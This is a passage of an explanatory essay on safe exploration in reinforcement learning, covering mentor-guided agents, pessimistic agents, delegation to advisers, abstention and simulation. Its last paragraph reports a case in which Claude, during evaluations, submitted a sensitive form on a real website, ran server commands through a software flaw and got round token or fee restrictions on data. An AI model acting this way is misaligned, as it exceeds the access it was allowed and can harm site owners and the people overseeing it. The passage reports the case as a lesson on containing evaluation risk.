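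An agent that explores only when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss will often stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example based on AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world and weights each by its probability. One action always earns 0.5. A second earns nothing at first and may start earning 1 at some unknown step, but the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to this never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start and giving up if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never earn anything rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent chooses the action that earns 0.5. If the second action starts earning 1 at step 101, the agent never learns that it could have doubled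 its reward. This example involves no danger, and a chance of ruin would make the agent stop sooner.

### Letting a mentor go first

An agent can learn about dangerous places without exploring them itself if someone who knows them chooses the actions. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information by doing so. Since it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

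The test of Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor act on about 7% of its steps and earned more on average than the mentor did. It also earned more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. The guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration safe, so Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief when it isn't exploring.

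*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this remaining danger. The agent keeps its most probable world models, enough for their combined probability to reach $\beta$, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It hands over to the mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

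Suppose the courier can earn 0.7 by taking the corridor. It believes a side passage has a 97% chance of being a shortcut worth 0.8 and a 3% chance of being an open stairwell worth 0. The expected value of the passage is 0.776, so an ordinary agent takes it. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic agent takes it too, because the shortcut model covers more than 95% of its belief. With $\beta=0.99$, the pessimistic agent also has to consider the stairwell, so it takes the corridor.

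The main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before, subject to a technical limit on how hard the event is to detect. Among the agent's models is one that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives no reward ever again. No evidence can count against this model more than against the true one while $E$ hasn't happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in mind and avoids causing $E$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

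$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the model with the disaster divided by $w(\mu)$. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.99999$. If the mentor acts alone for long enough to raise the agent's belief in the true world to 50%, $\beta=0.9995$ is enough. The designers don't have to describe the disaster or even imagine it.

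But an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented accident would also avoid an unprecedented cure, unless the mentor found it first. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the larger one more often. The agent is impractical, though, since nobody could compute its beliefs except with very simple models, and Cohen and Hutter prove only what happens in the limit, not how long it takes.

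### Delegating one action at a time

Kosoy's method gives bounds on how fast the agent learns. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an adviser behaves in it. It samples one hypothesis, as in posterior sampling, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the adviser act instead and watches.

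The adviser has to avoid traps and have at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every state, but it needn't be good at the task. The agent learns for itself which of the safe actions work best.

If the agent plans about $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, the bound on its total loss compared with the best policy grows as $H^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations grows as $H^{1/4}$. Making $H$ 16 times as large doubles the number of delegations and multiplies the bound on total loss by eight, which halves the bound on loss per step. To get this result, Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. The agent also discards hypotheses that become too improbable, so there is a small chance that it discards the true one and enters a trap.

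Outside grid worlds, an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore let the agent apply what it has learned to similar states and ask a mentor for help when the current state is unlike any it knows. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even with infinitely many states and no restarts.

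The drawback is slow learning. Over $T$ steps, the bound on the total loss grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in which states can differ. Halving the bound on the average loss per step takes 16 times as many steps if $n=1$, and about 4 million times as many if $n=10$.

All these methods need a mentor who is available and avoids disasters. Some people could avoid disasters without being able to explain the danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor might never take a complicated and fatal sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise it as fatal when an agent begins it. This is a reason to have the mentor act rather than veto the agent's actions.

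*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets an agent learn without a mentor by allowing it to abstain, for a reward of zero, when a situation looks unfamiliar. The agent can then work outwards from what it knows, but it has no safe way to begin if everything it meets is very unfamiliar. Doing nothing must also be safe, which it isn't for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Other researchers restrict the agent to actions that it can probably reverse. Such an agent won't explore places it can't return from, and it has to know something about places it hasn't visited to recognise which ones those are.

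### Failing somewhere else

Developers can also let an agent fail in a simulator, where a driving agent can crash thousands of times before it drives on a real road. But programmers can simulate only the dangers they know about. An agent that explores inside a learned world model has a similar problem, because the model may predict success for an action that would be fatal in reality. Kosoy doubts that simulations capture enough of the physical world for tasks such as surgery, and Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations its training didn't cover.

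Simulation can still greatly reduce the risk. If it cuts the risk per step from 0.1% to 0.001%, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. But its chance of surviving 100,000 steps is only 37%, unless it keeps learning to avoid danger.

Another option is to let an agent explore a part of the real world where its mistakes do limited damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents do this for years, arranging a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. The child learns enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. They think we may need a theory of parenting for artificial agents.

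Mistakes that language models make during tests can have effects outside the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. They show that an evaluation can have effects that restarting the model won't undo, such as a form that someone has already received, though they were not experiments in exploration and don't show that Claude was trying to learn anything. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company suspended live web access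 for its internal evaluations. That makes mistakes easier to contain, but the evaluations will reveal less about how the models behave on real websites.
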